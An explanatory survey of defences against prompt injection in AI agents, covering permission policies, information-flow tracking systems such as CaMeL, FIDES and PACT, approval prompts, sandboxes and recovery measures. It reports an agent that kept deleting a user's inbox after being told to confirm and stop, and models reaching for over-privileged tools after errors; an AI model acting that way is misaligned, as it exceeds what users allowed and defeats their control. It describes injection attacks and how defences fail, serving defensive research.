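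According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), about half of Claude Code's active command-line users in June 2026 had written a rule that let some shell commands run without approval. Many of these rules allowed any command, or any Python program, which is nearly as broad.

### A policy written from the request

A policy for a single task can be much narrower. Shi, He and colleagues (2025) describe *Progent*, a system in which a language model writes the policy and ordinary code enforces it. Each rule names a tool and sets conditions on its arguments. For example, a rule might allow the agent to send Slack messages only to the user. Progent blocks any call that no rule allows and returns the reason to the agent, so the agent can try something else. These rules resemble CapScope's capabilities, but they apply to named tools rather than to types of effect.

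The model writes the first policy from the user's request and the list of tools, before the agent has read any emails or web pages. Text planted in those sources therefore can't influence that policy, although a misleading tool description might.

Shi and colleagues tested this on the AgentDojo benchmark, using GPT-4o as both the agent and the policy writer. They allowed harmless read-only tools for every task and left out two attacks that only steered the agent towards a different legitimate hotel. A fixed initial policy reduced the share of attacks that succeeded from 39.9 percent, with no defence, to 2.5 percent.

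So most of the protection came from a decision made before the agent read anything untrusted. The drawback is that, for the request about Alice's email, the first policy only allows the agent to find the email, not to carry out the instructions in it.

A user can also check a generated policy before it takes effect. In *AC4A* (2026), a user can ask in plain language for the agent to have access to their July calendar. A model turns the request into a formal permission, which the user can edit. Users also have to keep track of overlapping permissions, because removing one doesn't end the agent's access if another still grants it.

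### Revising the policy as the task runs

Progent can revise its policy after each tool call. A model first decides whether the call could justify a change, without seeing the result. If it could, the model reads the result and proposes a new policy. An attacker may have written part of that result, so Progent doesn't trust the proposal. An SMT solver, a program that settles logical questions, compares the old policy P with the proposed policy P′:

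A(P′) ⊆ A(P)

Here A(P) is the set of tool calls that P allows. If the condition holds, the proposal is a narrowing, and Progent applies it automatically. If the new policy allows even one call that the old one didn't, it is an expansion and needs approval.

Suppose Alice's email contains a request for a summary of the user's recent emails, to be sent on Slack. The model proposes adding tools for reading email and using Slack, and the user approves this expansion. The agent then looks up the user's Slack name, and Progent narrows the policy so that messages can go only to that name. One of the recent emails contains a planted instruction to forward the inbox to a stranger. Even if this leads the model to propose a rule that allows sending email, the solver will detect an expansion and the user can refuse it.

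On AgentDojo, only 6 percent of policy updates were expansions. When Progent automatically approved every expansion, 1.0 percent of attacks succeeded, compared with 2.5 percent under a policy that never changed. The rate was presumably lower because updates that narrowed the policy still took effect. Refusing every expansion was safer still, but would make some tasks impossible.

No attacks succeeded when a person reviewed the first policy and every expansion. However, the researchers assumed a careful reviewer who would never let the agent send money to just anyone. This result shows what ideal approval could achieve, but ordinary users may be much less careful.

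On a second benchmark, Agent Security Bench, automatic approval reduced the attack success rate from 70.3 to 3.9 percent. Most of the remaining failures involved harmful tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled those of legitimate tools. Shi and colleagues doubt that a person could have told the two apart without knowing which tools to trust.

*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) warns that hostile text could lead Progent's update step to relax the policy. The solver prevents this from happening silently, but someone still has to refuse the expansion. In principle, planted text could also get the model to narrow the policy by removing a permission the task needs. The attacker would gain no new power, but the agent might fail to finish its work.

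### Risk-aware causal gating

Iyer and Babu, whose risk ratings for tools appeared earlier, propose a different way to change permissions during a task. Their system, risk-aware causal gating, hides a tool from the model until the task needs it and a trusted step has authorised its use.

A developer first records which facts each tool needs, which facts it produces, how risky it is and what authorisation it requires. Sending an email, for example, requires a confirmed recipient. Before each step, ordinary code looks for the chain of tools with the lowest score that leads from the facts already established to the user's goal:

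score = number of tools + λ × total risk points

The operator chooses λ, and at higher values the system accepts a longer chain of tools to avoid a risky one. The model then sees only the tools for the next step. If that step involves a risky tool that has not been authorised, the system offers a tool that can obtain authorisation, such as one that confirms the recipient. If no trusted tool can do this, the system stops and asks for help.

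Iyer and Babu wrote 80 tasks in which a risky tool was tempting, and tested each with three wordings of a planted instruction, for 240 trials. They first replaced the language model with a simple program that obeyed a planted instruction whenever the relevant tool was visible. Every attack succeeded when all 100 or so tools were visible. The success rate fell to 25 percent when only the tools needed next were visible, regardless of risk, and to zero with causal gating.

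They then ran the last two arrangements with seven commercial models, including Claude Opus 4 and Amazon's Nova Pro. Every model made the injected call in 25 percent of trials without the risk check and in none with it. All seven also completed every task that needed authorisation. Gating used about 17 percent more tokens, because the agent sometimes needed an extra step to get authorisation.

These figures are less impressive than they look, because the 25 percent is exactly the share of tasks the researchers built with a risky shortcut. Where the hosting service allowed it, they also forced the models to choose one of the visible tools, which probably explains why seven models got identical results. The experiment confirms that a model can't call a tool the software has withheld, but it doesn't show how often the system would withhold the right tools in ordinary work.

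The value of λ also matters. The system never blocked a task by withholding a tool the task needed when λ was 2, but it blocked half of the tasks that required authorisation when λ was 0.5.

Causal gating fails if an attacker can forge the authorisation. When the researchers let planted text mark a recipient as confirmed, attacks again succeeded 25 percent of the time. The developer must therefore choose carefully which steps count as confirmation. In the benchmark, reading an email can confirm the recipient from the message's verified details. A stranger's email can also have a verified sender, so a real system would presumably need a stricter test.

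Causal gating doesn't check a tool's arguments once the tool becomes visible, so a hijacked agent with permission to send a reply could send it to the wrong person. Progent's rules do check arguments, and a developer could use both systems.

### Leaving the choice to the model

A simpler arrangement would give the agent both weak and powerful tools and rely on the model to use the weakest one that works. In *When Lower Privileges Suffice*, Yang, Bu and colleagues (2026) tested whether models do this. In each of 544 simulated scenarios, a model had a task and six tools that could each complete it, three with limited privileges and three with broader ones. For a question about the user's calendar, for instance, one tool might read only the calendar while another could also read email and files.

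The limited tools sometimes returned temporary errors unrelated to permissions, such as a connection failure. The model had up to five turns. Yang and colleagues counted a scenario as over-privileged if the model used a powerful tool before it had tried all the limited ones.

Six of the eleven models did this in more than 30 percent of scenarios. The small open model Qwen3-8B had the highest rate, at 64.9 percent. Claude 4.6 Sonnet, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5 stayed below 10 percent.

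Even GPT-5.2, a fairly careful model, became less careful when tools failed. It chose a powerful tool immediately in only 5 scenarios, after one limited tool failed in 13, and after two failed in 35. The models often used an administrator's tool after a connection error, though such an error is no reason to use one.

General safety training didn't reliably stop models from choosing over-privileged tools. One method reduced Qwen2.5-7B's harmfulness score on a test of malicious requests from 41.9 to 6.7 percent, but the model's rate of over-privileged choices rose from 50.4 to 60.7 percent. Refusing malicious requests is evidently a different skill from choosing a suitably limited tool for a legitimate one. Instructions to prefer limited tools helped somewhat, though less after a failure. Training specifically on tool choice worked better and reduced Qwen3-8B's rate of over-privileged choices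 to 27 percent.

Nobody attacked the agents in these tests, and newer models may do better. Still, the results are a good reason not to let a model decide how much access it needs. If the harness withholds the administrator's tool, the agent can't turn to it after a connection error. The harness can retry the limited tool and consult the user if it keeps failing.

### Asking the user

An approval prompt lets the person who knows what they wanted decide whether the agent should proceed. Someone who had asked for an out-of-office reply would probably notice a resignation letter awaiting approval. The prompt also appears before an irreversible step, while they can still stop it.

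The harness has to enforce the instructions in a prompt, because they are only text that the model can follow or ignore. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, mentions a safety researcher who told an open-source agent to confirm before acting. The agent began deleting messages from her real inbox anyway, and didn't stop when she told it to.

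People do refuse some unwanted actions. Yan had 113 people without software backgrounds supervise a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass. Participants who had to approve every action blocked about 60 percent of the unwanted ones and about 6 percent of the necessary ones.

Software developers see many more prompts than this. Anthropic's earlier post reported that Claude Code users accepted 93 percent of them, and by August 2026 Anthropic put the figure at 97 percent. Most of the commands were probably harmless, so the high acceptance rate doesn't prove carelessness. But users rejected 39 percent of the plans Claude presented for approval, which suggests they pay more attention to an occasional question about the whole task.

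Anthropic also ran a controlled test with 1,053 paid testers on a coding project. Once in each session, the researchers replaced the text of an ordinary prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6 percent of testers refused it. Testers caught about 17 percent of these commands early in a session, but about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts.

The testers weren't working on their own projects and had little to lose, so they may have been less careful than usual. Anthropic published the result when it made an automatic alternative the default, so it had an interest in showing that prompts work badly. Yan's participants did much better, probably because they had only 18 decisions to make and read plain descriptions of the actions instead of shell commands. Even so, the decline over a session is consistent with habituation.

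It also means that a narrower scope can make an agent less safe if everything outside the scope becomes a question:

harmful actions = attempts inside the scope + attempts outside it × share the user approves

Suppose a hijacked agent attempts ten harmful actions. A broad scope allows four of them but leads to few prompts, so the user catches 17 percent of the other six, and about nine go through on average. A narrow scope allows only one but leads to so many prompts that the user catches just 5 percent of the other nine, and an average of 9.55 go through. The ten attempts are invented, but the two catch rates are Anthropic's. If the harness refused everything outside the narrow scope without asking, only one harmful action would go through, but the agent would also fail at any task that needed more access.

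In Yan's study, people who set rules in advance blocked only about 40 percent of unwanted actions, compared with 60 percent for people who decided on each action individually. The first group chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which left most decisions for later, and when asked, they approved 133 of 199 unwanted actions. Perhaps having set rules made them feel protected. The comparison isn't fully randomised, because Yan assigned some later recruits only to the group that set rules.

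Commercial products offer little between asking the user constantly and letting the agent decide. Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, compared five of these products with 21 research proposals. ChatGPT's ordinary chat mode asked about every action that needed permission, and Michael and Roesner found no way to approve any in advance. ChatGPT's agent mode offered no permission settings for the remote browser. Even with its "Needs approval" setting on, Claude's chatbot created an email draft without asking, on the grounds that the user's request implied permission.

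### Predicting the answer

If users give similar answers to similar questions, software could learn to answer for them. In *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) asked 205 people which personal data an assistant could share in various situations. They then used a model to predict each person's decisions from their earlier answers and those of similar people.

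The system was right 85.1 percent of the time, or 94.4 percent when limited to high-confidence answers. For someone with no earlier answers, accuracy was 66.9 percent, and even a few answers improved this considerably. A system like this could reduce the number of prompts by asking the user only about uncertain cases.

Wu and colleagues studied data sharing rather than actions such as payments or deletions, where one wrong prediction could do serious damage. Even a correct prediction can repeat a user's bad decision, since their participants often granted too much or too little access. A model that learns from careless approvals will also approve requests carelessly.

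Claude Code's auto mode became the default on most individual and team plans in August 2026. It checks whether the user has authorised an action instead of predicting what they would click. If its simpler rules don't already allow the action, a separate model checks the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. That model doesn't see web pages, files or other tool results, so text planted there can't reach it directly. It blocked 89 percent of the dangerous commands in the test with paid testers.

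In an earlier test, the checking model wrongly blocked 0.4 percent of 10,000 ordinary actions and missed 17 percent of 52 real cases in which Claude had gone too far. Anthropic found that in most of the misses, the checking model had detected the danger but was wrong about what the user had agreed to. A user who says "clean up the PR", for example, hasn't necessarily agreed to let the agent overwrite the project's history. Anthropic still recommends that people review Claude's actions themselves when it makes high-stakes changes to live systems.

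## What a scoped capability does not prevent

Even if an agent has exactly the permissions its job requires, an attacker can still get it to misuse one of them, combine two that are harmless on their own to cause harm, or run an approved command that executes a stranger's code.

### A supplier changes banks

Arcjet's *Anatomy of an Agent Incident* gives an invented example of misuse. A company's support agent can look up suppliers, update their details and pay their invoices. A fraudster who has been reading the company's mailbox for a week writes in posing as a supplier, quotes a real invoice number and asks the company to use a new bank account. The agent looks up the supplier, changes the account and pays the invoice.

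Every call is within the agent's scope. A cap on payments wouldn't help, because the invoice is real and the amount is correct, and neither would a list of approved suppliers, because the supplier is on it. A list of approved account numbers would stop the payment, but the agent can change that list because keeping it up to date is part of its job. The email, like those fraudsters send to human clerks, reads like ordinary business, so a filter that looks for planted commands would probably pass it.

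The best reply to this objection is to restrict where an argument's value can come from. The agent may change an account number, but not to one it took from an email.

### Tracking where a value came from

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2025, does this by dividing the work between two models, an arrangement Willison had proposed in 2023. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, describe how it works:

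1. A planning model reads the user's request, but no outside text, and writes a short Python program containing the tool calls the task needs.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary code, runs the program.
3. When the program needs something from untrusted text, such as a summary of an email, a second model reads the text and returns a value. This model has no tools.
4. The interpreter keeps track of which sources contributed to each value, and checks the operator's policies before each tool call.

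Planted text can influence which of the program's branches runs, but it can't add a tool call. That limit alone wouldn't stop the supplier fraud, because a program for handling supplier emails would already include a call to change the account. The operator also needs a policy, such as one that rejects any account number derived from an email.

Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, present FIDES, a Microsoft system that puts two labels on every piece of data. The integrity label is either trusted or untrusted, and the confidentiality label lists who may read the data. When the agent combines x and y, the result is trusted only if both were, and its readers are those who could read both:

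readers(x combined with y) = readers(x) ∩ readers(y)

If Alice and Bob may read one document, and Bob and Carol may read another, only Bob may read a summary of the two.

FIDES hides untrusted values from its planning model behind placeholders. The model can pass a placeholder to a tool without seeing the value, or have an isolated model answer a narrow question about it, such as whether an email contains a meeting request. If the planning model reads the hidden text itself, its whole context becomes untrusted, and the policy then blocks consequential actions such as payments. In the supplier example, the new account number would be untrusted, so FIDES could block the agent from saving it.

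Fan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Granularity Mismatch in Agent Security*, argue that a rule for a whole tool call is too crude. Suppose a user asks an agent to summarise a web page and email the summary to their boss. The page has to shape the body of the email, but it should never determine the recipient. Their system, PACT, gives each argument a role, such as target, command, credential or content, and each role requires a minimum level of trust. Outside content has the lowest level, followed by tool results, the user's instructions and trusted constants. A value with several sources gets the level of the least trusted one. PACT allows a call only if every argument passes:

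trust(value) ≥ minimum trust(role)

A bank account is a target, so the agent could not fill it in with a number from an email. It could still copy the email into a note on the supplier's file, because the note is content.

Fan and colleagues overstate the contrast with earlier systems, because Costa and colleagues also describe a FIDES policy that requires a trusted recipient but allows an untrusted message.

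Tracking also has to continue after data is stored. If the false account number reaches the supplier's record, a later payment will use the number from the company's own database, which looks like a reliable source. When Fan and colleagues turned off tracking between steps in a controlled test, PACT's security score fell from 100 to 80 percent. In FIDES's formal model, anything a tool writes takes on the labels of the data that went into it. A company would have to keep those labels in its database, perhaps for months.

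### What the tracking costs

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on the AgentDojo benchmark with GPT-4o. Against an ordinary agent, 152 planted instructions succeeded. With FIDES and its policies, none succeeded after the researchers removed a few cases that the benchmark had misjudged.

The agent also completed far fewer tasks. Without attacks, its completion rate fell from 98.8 to 52.5 percent on banking tasks and from 93.3 to 47.6 percent on Slack tasks. Some loss was unavoidable under these policies, but hiding untrusted values reduced it. An ordinary agent under similar policies completed 37.5 percent of the banking tasks and 20 percent of the Slack tasks.

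Fan and colleagues compared all three systems on AgentDojo's 97 ordinary tasks and 27 attack goals. These are the results for their three strongest models:

| Defence | Tasks completed, Qwen-max | Tasks completed, Qwen2.5-72B | Tasks completed, GPT-4o-mini | Attack goals resisted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.4% | 46.4% | 59.8% | 24 to 26 of 27 |
| FIDES | 50.5% | 48.5% | 55.7% | 24 to 26 of 27 |
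| CaMeL | 29.9% | 28.9% | 30.9% | 27 of 27 |
| PACT | 38.1% | 42.3% | 46.4% | 27 of 27 |

PACT completed more tasks than CaMeL at the same level of security, but the security test was easy. Agents with no defence resisted all but one to three of the 27 attack goals, and 27 is too few to rule out a failure rate of several percent. FIDES did no better than no defence here, although it stopped every real attack in its developers' own test. Fan and colleagues may have set FIDES up differently.

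*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security*, a 2025 survey, describes CaMeL's task performance as comparable to that of an undefended agent. But Peters-Gill and colleagues found that CaMeL lowered agents' completion rate on a benchmark of multi-step professional tasks. The drop averaged 21.6 percentage points across five models, but was 13.4 points for the two strongest, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5. Stronger models are presumably better at writing a program for data they haven't seen.

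PACT's protection depends on its labels, which it has to infer. On 20 real tools, it assigned the right role to 87.1 percent of arguments and identified the right source for 77.4 percent of values. A wrong role mostly blocks legitimate work, but a source that PACT trusts too much can let an attack through.

### True and false requests

Even perfect tracking shows only where the account number came from. Real suppliers also announce new bank accounts by email, so a rule strict enough to stop the fraud will also block legitimate changes. The same problem caused many of FIDES's failures on banking tasks. The user had asked the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it, and the policy blocked the payment once the agent had read the file.

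So a company needs some way to turn an untrusted value into a trusted one. In PACT, a trusted procedure can issue a certificate that clears one value for one role, while the system keeps a record of the original source. For a supplier, the procedure could be a phone call to the number already on file. Trusting any email from the supplier's genuine address would be much weaker, because a fraudster may have broken into the supplier's mailbox.

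False information can also do harm where the policy allows untrusted text. Costa and colleagues give the example of an email that leads the isolated model to produce an empty summary. FIDES would deliver that summary to the right person, who might then miss something important. PACT doesn't cover harmful text in a content argument either.

### Agents that use a screen

Tracking is harder when an agent clicks and types, because the arguments are only positions on a screen. Planning without seeing the screen is also harder. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026), the planning model wrote branches for every situation it could foresee, such as a cookie notice or a browser that was already open. The average plan had about 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with 5 and 4 on AgentDojo.

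With Claude Sonnet 4.5, the system kept up to 57 percent of the unprotected agent's performance when allowed five attempts at each task, and 28 percent when allowed one. A misleading page could also steer the agent into a harmful branch that the plan already contained, which the researchers call branch steering. Neither of the two extra checks they tried reliably prevented it.

*Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks* (Zingrillo, Foerster and colleagues, 2026) describes COBRA, a system that adds limits to each branch. COBRA checks the web request that a click produces, including its destination and, where it has a description of the site, the values in the request's fields. It stopped all 199 attacks in the researchers' benchmark. Foerster and colleagues' system allowed 65 of the 74 attacks that could run on it.

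COBRA's effect on ordinary work depended on the models. On 361 computer tasks, with up to five attempts each, Claude Sonnet 5 completed 51.0 percent alone and 38.8 percent inside COBRA. A small screen-reading model improved from 23.5 to 36.8 percent because COBRA paired it with GPT-5 as the planner.

COBRA is designed to ask the user for any important value that appears only in untrusted content. In 11 test tasks, a simulated user answered either with the value or with permission to use the record on file. COBRA completed 10 of the 11 tasks when given the value, but stopped every time when given permission to use the record. No attack succeeded in either case. The supplier's old account number is also a record on file, so a safe system could still be unable to pay a legitimate invoice.

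*SPIDES* applies labels like those of FIDES to web pages. The website's operator marks which parts of a page are untrusted, such as customer reviews, and which are private. Across five models, the agent completed between 67.1 and 86.1 percent of ordinary tasks. It needed an average of 1.84 approvals per completed task, and the researchers assumed that the user always answered correctly. The method also requires websites to add the labels, which they have little reason to do until many people use such agents.

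*Prismata* (2026) labels the parts of a page by origin without requiring the operator to supply each label. It removes what the task doesn't need and lets the agent read the remaining untrusted parts but not click on them. *Flowsh* (2026) brings information-flow control to the command shell.

### Permissions that combine

An agent that can read a private file and write to a public page can publish the file, though neither permission is dangerous alone. Bouras and colleagues say CapScope does not prevent this, because both the read and the write are permitted.

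Splitting permissions between two agents doesn't stop an injected instruction from using both sets if one agent can instruct the other. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system of three agents, each protected by CaMeL. One could query a database, another could send emails and Slack messages, and an orchestrator passed work between them. The user asked the system to summarize some job applicants and send the summary to a colleague on Slack. An instruction that the researchers had planted in the database caused the messaging agent to also email the applicants' details to an outside address.

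The first two agents correctly treated the database text as untrusted data, but the orchestrator included the summary in its request to the messaging agent, which treated the whole request as coming from its user. CaMeL protected each agent from its own tool results, but the messaging agent received no indication that part of its instructions came from a stranger.

Peters-Gill and colleagues prove that the problem extends beyond their example. If agents can include results from an untrusted tool in their requests to one another, at least one user request will allow a stranger's text to change another agent's plan.

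The limit therefore has to cover the whole chain, including every agent that another can instruct. Unless something controls the flow of data, a cautious developer should assume that anything one agent in the chain can read may end up anywhere another can write. CapScope's limit on delegation restricts every agent to what the task needs, but it doesn't track the data that passes between agents.

The researchers' solution, multi-CaMeL, splits each request between agents into an instruction, which the receiving agent's planning model reads, and a set of values, which that model never receives. The interpreter rejects any instruction that depends on a tool's output, and the values keep their labels when they move to the next agent.

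Across five models, the average attack success rate was 12.9 percent with no protection, 0.2 percent with a separate CaMeL for each agent, and zero with multi-CaMeL. On the professional tasks, multi-CaMeL lowered performance by 3.2 percentage points more than separate CaMeLs did. The researchers tested multi-CaMeL without any policies on data, so these results don't show whether it would stop frauds like the supplier's, in which the plan stays the same. The labels would also be lost if an agent in the chain belonged to a company that didn't use the system.

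A rule about the order of actions could help with the supplier. For example, the harness could block payments to an account that has changed during the same session until somebody confirms it. This needs a record of earlier calls, which a check on one call at a time doesn't have. Costa and colleagues say FIDES could be extended to check a session's history. Arcjet, which sells checks for agents' tool calls, acknowledges that its product records the sequence but can't yet block a payment because of it. Someone also has to think of each dangerous sequence in advance, and a fraudster could avoid a rule that covers only one session by waiting until the next.

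### Commands that run other people's code

An approved command such as `pytest` can run a stranger's code, so CapScope also needs a sandbox. CapScope lets agents use common search commands such as `grep`, which can read files outside the folders the agent's read permission covers. Bouras and colleagues rely on the sandbox to block those reads as well.

A sandbox limits a running process and everything that process starts, whoever wrote the code. Suppose an agent runs a project's tests in a sandbox that contains a copy of the project, with no network connection and no access tokens. A malicious module could ruin the copy, but it couldn't read the user's other files, send anything out or publish a package in the user's name. The same limits would apply to a package's install script.

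Limits on file access, network access and credentials each cover a gap in the others. Code that can read only one project can still upload it if the network is open. Code that can reach only GitHub can still change whatever a token in the sandbox allows.

Many projects have to download packages before their tests will run, so developers open the network to a few addresses. The sandbox can check the address, but it generally can't determine whether an upload to a permitted site is part of the job or a theft.

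A sandbox also doesn't prevent harmful changes that its permissions allow. If the code inside can edit the project, it can add a back door to the login page, which causes harm when a developer accepts the change and runs the program outside the sandbox. A malicious test can also falsely report success. Someone still has to review the changes and test results.

A local sandbox has no effect on code that runs on another company's server. Zingrillo and colleagues tested COBRA on 1,223 attacks in which a tool's description contained hidden instructions. COBRA blocked the 1,210 attacks that changed the agent's choice of tool or its arguments. In the other 13, the agent made the correct call, but the server did something harmful with it.

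### Guarantees or better models

Researchers disagree about how much of this effort belongs outside the model. Costa and colleagues argue that fields such as banking and medicine need deterministic guarantees, which training and filters can't give. The strongest evidence for their position comes from *SPIDES*. It assumes that whenever a model reads an attacker's text, the attacker can choose the model's response, yet none of its 56 attacks succeeded with any of the five models. More persuasive planted text wouldn't change this result, as long as the labels are correct and the browser and website are free of ordinary security flaws.

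Kim and colleagues, several of whom work at Google, argue that strict limits get in the way every day even though most agents rarely meet an attack. Their defense, CausalArmor, measures how much each piece of text influenced a risky action and intervenes only if an outside passage had about as much influence as the user's request, or more. It then removes the suspicious instructions and has the agent decide again. On two benchmarks, it brought attack success close to zero while keeping speed and task completion near those of an undefended agent.

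Kim and colleagues also derive an upper bound on the chance that an attack succeeds:

P(success) ≤ T × M × e^−(β + γ)

T is the number of steps and M is the number of harmful actions available. β measures how strongly the model prefers the right action when there is no outside text, and γ measures how strongly the text left after cleaning steers it away from harmful actions. The bound is a much weaker guarantee than a rule that blocks the call, because it holds only if β and γ are both positive, and an attacker will look for cases where the cleaning fails.

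Gong and Deng measured how often strict rules block harmless actions. Their system, PlanGuard, lists the tool calls it expects from the user's request alone. When it blocked every call that didn't match the list exactly, it stopped all the attacks in their test, but it also blocked 27 percent of harmless cases in one set and 38 percent in another. Many of the blocked calls differed from the list only in wording, such as "last_week" and "lastweek". Letting a language model judge calls with mismatched arguments reduced these errors to about 1 and 3 percent, and still no attack succeeded.

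That is a large improvement, but it relies partly on a model's judgment. Ordinary code still blocks any tool that isn't on the list, while a model decides whether the call's arguments are acceptable. That model also reads the agent's stated reasons for the call, which planted text may have influenced.

Better models strengthen the case for training. In Peters-Gill and colleagues' test, none of 949 attacks succeeded against GPT-5.5 with no outside protection, and 1.5 percent succeeded against Claude Fable 5. CaMeL therefore had no attacks to stop on GPT-5.5, but it still reduced the number of ordinary tasks completed. The researchers warn that the benchmark's attacks may be too weak, since larger contests have produced successful attacks on every leading model tested.

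Microsoft researchers built FIDES and worked on *SPIDES*, and Google Research hosts CaMeL's code, so the division isn't between companies and universities. Developers can also combine the methods, because a trained model can work inside a strict limit. The case for a strict limit is strong when an agent can make a bank transfer or delete live data, since one failure can outweigh many blocked tasks. Detection is probably enough for a summary that a person will read anyway.

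### Undo, delays and spending caps

Recovery measures reduce the loss after both the model and its limits have failed. If an attack would cost L, someone notices it in time with probability d, and the company can then recover a share r of the loss, the expected loss is:

L × (1 − d × r)

Undo increases r. Version history lets a developer restore a file that an agent has overwritten, provided the agent can't delete the history too. But the company can undo changes only in systems it controls. A clerk can restore the supplier's old account number in seconds, but this doesn't recover money already sent to the new one.

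A delay increases both d and r, because people have time to notice the payment while it can still be reversed. In an invented example, a false invoice is for $20,000, and the company holds payments to any new account for two days and tells the supplier about the change using the contact details already on file. If the supplier spots four in five such frauds, and cancelling the payment recovers the full amount, the expected loss falls from $20,000 to $4,000. This benefit depends on the warning, because the delay doesn't reduce the loss if nobody checks the payment during those two days.

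A spending cap limits the loss from fraudulent payments. A cap high enough for real invoices can't stop the first false payment, but a daily limit can stop the agent from paying ten more, even if nobody notices the fraud.

Arcjet recommends having a person approve changes to bank details and payment runs. It also warns that, by default, its basic check allows an action if the check itself fails, for example by timing out. For payments, the developer should reverse that default so that an error in the check blocks the payment.
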